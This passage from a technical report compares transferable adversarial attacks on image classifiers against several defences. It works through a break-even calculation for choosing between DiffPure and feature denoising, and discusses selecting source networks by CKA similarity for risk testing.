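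These ceilings give a minimum estimate of each attack's real success rate. OPS fooled the adversarially trained network on at least 37% of the images that network could otherwise classify correctly, randomised smoothing on at least 59%, and DiffPure on at least 88%. For DRA, the minimums are 53%, 81% and 73%. DRA beat OPS on the first two defences, although it did worse on most standard networks. This could be because DRA's fine-tuning makes its source slightly robust, as suggested earlier.

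The adversarially trained target was the hardest of the five to fool under both attacks, but its clean error rate appears to be high, so it does not represent the best robust networks well. The benchmark also relies mostly on standard source models, so an attacker with a robust source model might do better than most of these rates suggest.

The two benchmarks disagree about NRP as well as HGD. The 2026 study includes an attack that appears to be CDA under another name, which succeeded against NRP on 70.8% of images, compared with 3.9% in the other benchmark. The attack's generator may have been trained differently, but the result casts further doubt on whether NRP reliably removes this kind of perturbation.

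Targeted attacks separated the defences more clearly. Apart from OPS, no targeted attack produced the chosen label on more than 0.3% of images against adversarial training, 0.4% against randomised smoothing or 2.9% against DiffPure, but one reached 86.8% against HGD. OPS supposedly reached 45.2% against the adversarially trained network, but only 19.7% against an undefended VGG-16. This reversal is so unlikely that someone should repeat the run before relying on the result. One possible explanation is that the OPS results for defended models count any wrong answer as a success.

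Neither benchmark includes a stylised or a debiased network. The DRA and ACA studies described earlier come closest, but their results can't fill the table's empty cells because their attacks, images and sources differ from those of Zhao and colleagues.

### A worked choice between two defences

Without an attack, DiffPure is about ten points more accurate on the first benchmark's images than the adversarially trained network with feature denoising. CDA reduces DiffPure's accuracy to 38.0%, but the feature-denoising network's only to 77.4%.

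If an attacker alters a share $q$ of the images, the share of correct answers is

$$(1-q)\,A_{\text{clean}} + q\,A_{\text{attack}}$$

where $A_{\text{clean}}$ and $A_{\text{attack}}$ are the accuracies without and with the attack. The table applies this to 10,000 images, with CDA as the attack.

| Share of images attacked | Correct with DiffPure | Correct with feature denoising |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9,170 | 8,140 |
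| 1% | 9,116 | 8,136 |
| 10% | 8,633 | 8,100 |
| 30% | 7,559 | 8,020 |

At 10%, for example, DiffPure gets 8,253 of the 9,000 clean images right and 380 of the 1,000 attacked ones. The two defences break even when

$$q = \frac{91.7 - 81.4}{(91.7 - 81.4) + (77.4 - 38.0)} \approx 21\%$$

Under RFA, the break-even share rises to about 39%, because the feature-denoising network also loses a lot of accuracy. Under PGD there is no break-even point, because DiffPure is more accurate than the feature-denoising network even when every image is attacked (86.9% to 81.4%).

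Few services would expect an attack on a fifth of their images, so the number of correct answers is usually higher for the defence with the better clean accuracy. But this count gives all errors equal weight, and a banned image that gets through a filter may do much more harm than a mislabelled holiday photograph. If 1% of the images are attacked with CDA, feature denoising is the better choice if an error on an attacked image does more than about 26 times as much harm as an ordinary error. With RFA, the threshold is about 64 times.

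DiffPure can also do worse than it did under CDA or RFA. At 16/255, an attack that Wang, Zheng and colleagues computed through another purifier fooled DiffPure on every image. If DiffPure gets no attacked image right and the feature-denoising network keeps its 46.6% accuracy from RFA, the break-even share is about 18%. This estimate is rough because it combines two studies that used different images, and because both attacks exploit some knowledge of the defence.

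A defender could choose between these defences on inference compute alone. DiffPure needs about 150 denoising steps for every image, attacked or not. Feature denoising takes a lot of compute to train but little to run, and a defender who can use the published weights doesn't need to train it.

Before choosing a defence, a defender should measure accuracy on their own images instead of using the benchmark's figures. The break-even share depends directly on the ten-point gap in clean accuracy, which comes from comparing two different classifiers on a filtered set of photographs.

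### Choosing sources when not all can be tested

All these calculations depend on which source networks the tester tried, and an attacker may have a better one. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, argue that nobody can test every possible source. Earlier work they cite found that transferable adversarial examples can fill regions of about 25 dimensions around an image. To cover every case, a tester would have to find everywhere the target's regions overlap with those of every possible source.

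They propose choosing a few sources by how similar they are to the target. Their measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks respond to the same images. For each network, the tester makes a table showing how similar its internal responses are for every pair of images. If $K$ and $L$ are the two tables, then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

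HSIC measures how strongly two such tables vary together after subtracting their averages. The result is 1 if the two networks group the images in the same way and near 0 if their groupings are unrelated.

Cox and Bunzel recommend using more than two sources, preferably five or more, with at least one very similar to the target and at least one very different. The similar source is the most likely to share the target's weaknesses, and the different one may expose weaknesses that the similar one misses. As starting points, they suggest a CKA of at least 0.55 for similar sources and at most 0.35 for different ones. Most convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57 with one another, with a median of about 0.45, so these thresholds are near the ends of the usual range. The tester then fits a regression to the results to estimate the risk.

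The proposal includes no experiments. It relies on an earlier finding that CKA helps predict the success of transferred attacks. Its thresholds come from convolutional networks, so they may not suit transformers, purifiers or adversarially trained targets. Choosing sources by similarity can also miss the most dangerous one. In the tests described earlier, adversarial examples made on a slightly robust ResNet-50 fooled a standard Swin-B far more often than those made on a standard ResNet-50, and a CKA-based choice might not have included the slightly robust model.

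The regression is the weakest part. A straight line fitted to three to five sources is very uncertain. It also estimates how well a typical source would do, while an attacker can keep looking for an unusually good one. A tester should therefore report the highest success rate found alongside any estimate.

CKA is more useful for checking a set of sources that the tester has already chosen for other reasons. If the standard and robust sources in the minimum set described earlier all have similar CKA scores against the target, the tester can add a source from the missing end of the range with little extra work. This check needs only the networks' responses to clean images, so the tester can do it before computing any attacks.
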